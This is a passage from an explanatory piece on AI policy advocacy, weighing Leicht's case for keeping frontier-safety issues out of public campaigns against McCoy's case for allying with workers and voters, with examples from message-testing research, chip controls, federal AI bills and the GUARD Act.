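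Trippenbach and colleagues tested several themes on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize people, and messages about human extinction had the least in every demographic group. This is consistent with Battiston's experiment, since a message can do better than others and still affect few people. The researchers want the public to mobilize on AI, so they had a reason to look for messages that work.

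### Whether to seek attention

The public is least concerned about the risks that frontier-safety specialists prioritize. The specialists disagree about whether to join larger campaigns over jobs and children or to keep their own proposals out of public view.

In *Seductive Salience*, Leicht argues against seeking public attention in most cases. He thinks that once voters care a lot about some effect of AI, policy starts to follow their general mood. He expects that if unemployment rises for any reason, people will blame AI, and politicians will add AI to whatever they were already saying. Bernie Sanders was already campaigning against large corporations, so he came to favor a pause on data centers. Josh Hawley was already attacking big technology companies, so he became a critic of AI developers.

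Leicht accepts that some policies need public pressure, such as large payments for displaced workers, which he thinks Congress would never quietly agree to. For those issues, he wants advocates to prepare workable proposals before the public demands action. But he thinks frontier-safety rules and international treaties need precision, and that a slightly wrong version could do more harm than good. He wants industry and its critics to use their political money to keep candidates from making these subjects campaign issues while the two sides look for a compromise.

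There is good evidence for part of the claim that more participants meant more influence. Public attention helped to defeat the moratorium, but the alliance that opposed it shrank when its members had to agree on what to ask for. In Battiston's experiment, reading the pessimistic statement made people want government action, but it raised support for regulation, redistribution and education by about as much as the optimistic statement did. If legislators hear only that voters want action, they can respond with almost any policy.

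The history of chip controls counts against Leicht's argument, because policy made with little public attention was volatile too. A few specialists wrote the 2022 rules, and a few other people relaxed them three years later. Trump took little political risk in reversing the policy, since no organised group of voters would have noticed.

Alex McCoy, who organises on the left for the populist group Humans First, makes the opposite case in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. He argues that frontier-safety advocates will never match the industry's money and connections unless they ally with people who have their own power, such as workers and voters. He thinks Congress will eventually legislate on AI, and that the organised groups that show up will decide what the law contains. John Sherman, who runs a nonprofit that explains extinction risk to the public, says advocates should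 take "side roads" through children's safety and data centers.

The lobbying figures support McCoy's claim that business has far more people in Washington. Election spending supports it less well, since Public First, which favors stricter rules, spent more in 2026 than the industry's Leading the Future. Leicht similarly rejects comparing supporters of AI regulation to small charities fighting tobacco companies, because the supporters have money, staff and good access to officials. But some of that money comes from Anthropic and its chief executive. A movement that relies on one AI company to counter the others has reason to want members as well as donors, because that company's interests may change.

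Leicht wants to counter the industry's money by bargaining with the companies. He says that if they refuse every compromise, critics will rationally turn to the public, and the resulting laws will be worse for them than what they could have negotiated. He would use that threat to get an early agreement. But the threat works only if someone can carry it out, so his strategy depends on the kind of movement he would rather not see grow.

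The bills by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan are the closest thing to the compromise he describes. Members of both parties drafted detailed rules on audits and incident reports, which rallies alone would not have produced. Outside pressure also seems to have affected the bills, since the sponsors narrowed the preemption clause after hundreds of organisations and legislators objected. But Obernolte has not accepted Trahan's later change to a federal floor, which was one of the critics' main demands.

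Leicht admits that keeping an issue quiet is awkward in a democracy, but argues that elected representatives should have a chance to work out a policy before voters judge them on it, at least until the next presidential election. His argument would be more persuasive if keeping the issue quiet limited every group's access to policymakers equally. In December 2026, the White House discussed how to carry out its AI accord with the six companies that had signed it.

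Public campaigning has its own risks. The Center for AI Safety hired Sherman to run its public engagement and parted ways with him just over two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he said the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. He said he regretted the remarks.

Leicht also worries that a movement covering many AI issues would drop extinction risk when it came to writing a bill. The September 2026 letter to Senate leaders instead put safety standards ahead of rules on children's chatbots. But eight of the 20 organisations that signed it were frontier-safety groups, so the letter is weak evidence against Leicht's worry. The GUARD Act, which grew out of public anger over children's deaths, is a better test, and none of its main provisions deals with catastrophic risk.
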